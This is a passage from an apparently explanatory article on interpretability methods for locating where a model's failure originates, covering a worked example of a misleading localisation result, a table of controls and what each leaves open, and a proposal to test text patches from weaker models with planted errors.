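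Li and colleagues then grouped inputs for which the copying worked in both directions. In one group, conditions 1 and 2 almost never both held, so the right answer depended only on whether condition 3 held. The hidden state apparently tracked only condition 3. Each condition held half the time, so a state with only that information would pass all the tests where condition 3 holds in the source and 62.5% of the rest, or about 81% overall. That is close to the observed 78%, even though the hypothesis was wrong. The method excludes inputs that the model gets wrong, so it would need changes before anyone could use it to diagnose failures.

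### What each control establishes

The controls answer different doubts, and a localisation claim can pass several of them and still be wrong about the origin.

| Control | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Patches from noise, zeros or unrelated problems do worse | The content of the patch matters | The patch may contain the answer itself |
| The same kind of patch does worse at other sites | The site is a better place to intervene than those tested | The error may have arrived from an earlier site |
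| A patch from the failed run breaks a successful one | The site is necessary in the successful run | A site can be necessary without being at fault |
| The repair works on new problems with the site fixed | The choice of site wasn't just luck | Every site after the fault may pass too |
| The hypothesis predicts the results of specific swaps | The site carries the proposed information | The information may come from elsewhere |
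| The method finds planted faults | It can find the origin of that kind of fault | Natural failures may be less concentrated |
| The site's inputs are right and its own value is wrong | The error arises at the site | It may not affect the answer unless a repair confirms it |

Only the last two controls directly test where the failure began, and both need a reference. Karamat and colleagues had one when they flipped bits in a model's weights, because they knew which layer they had damaged. For an ordinary failure, the closest substitute is a successful run on a similar input, but the successful and failed runs may differ in many harmless ways before the error appears.

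These controls would be fairly easy to apply to text patches from a weaker model, because researchers can plant an error at a known line of a solution. They could then test a patch after each line of the solution and measure how far from the error patches still succeed. They would also need to test unrelated text as a control and use several target models, because models differ in how readily they use text they didn't generate. None of the studies described here has combined planted errors with patches from a weaker model.
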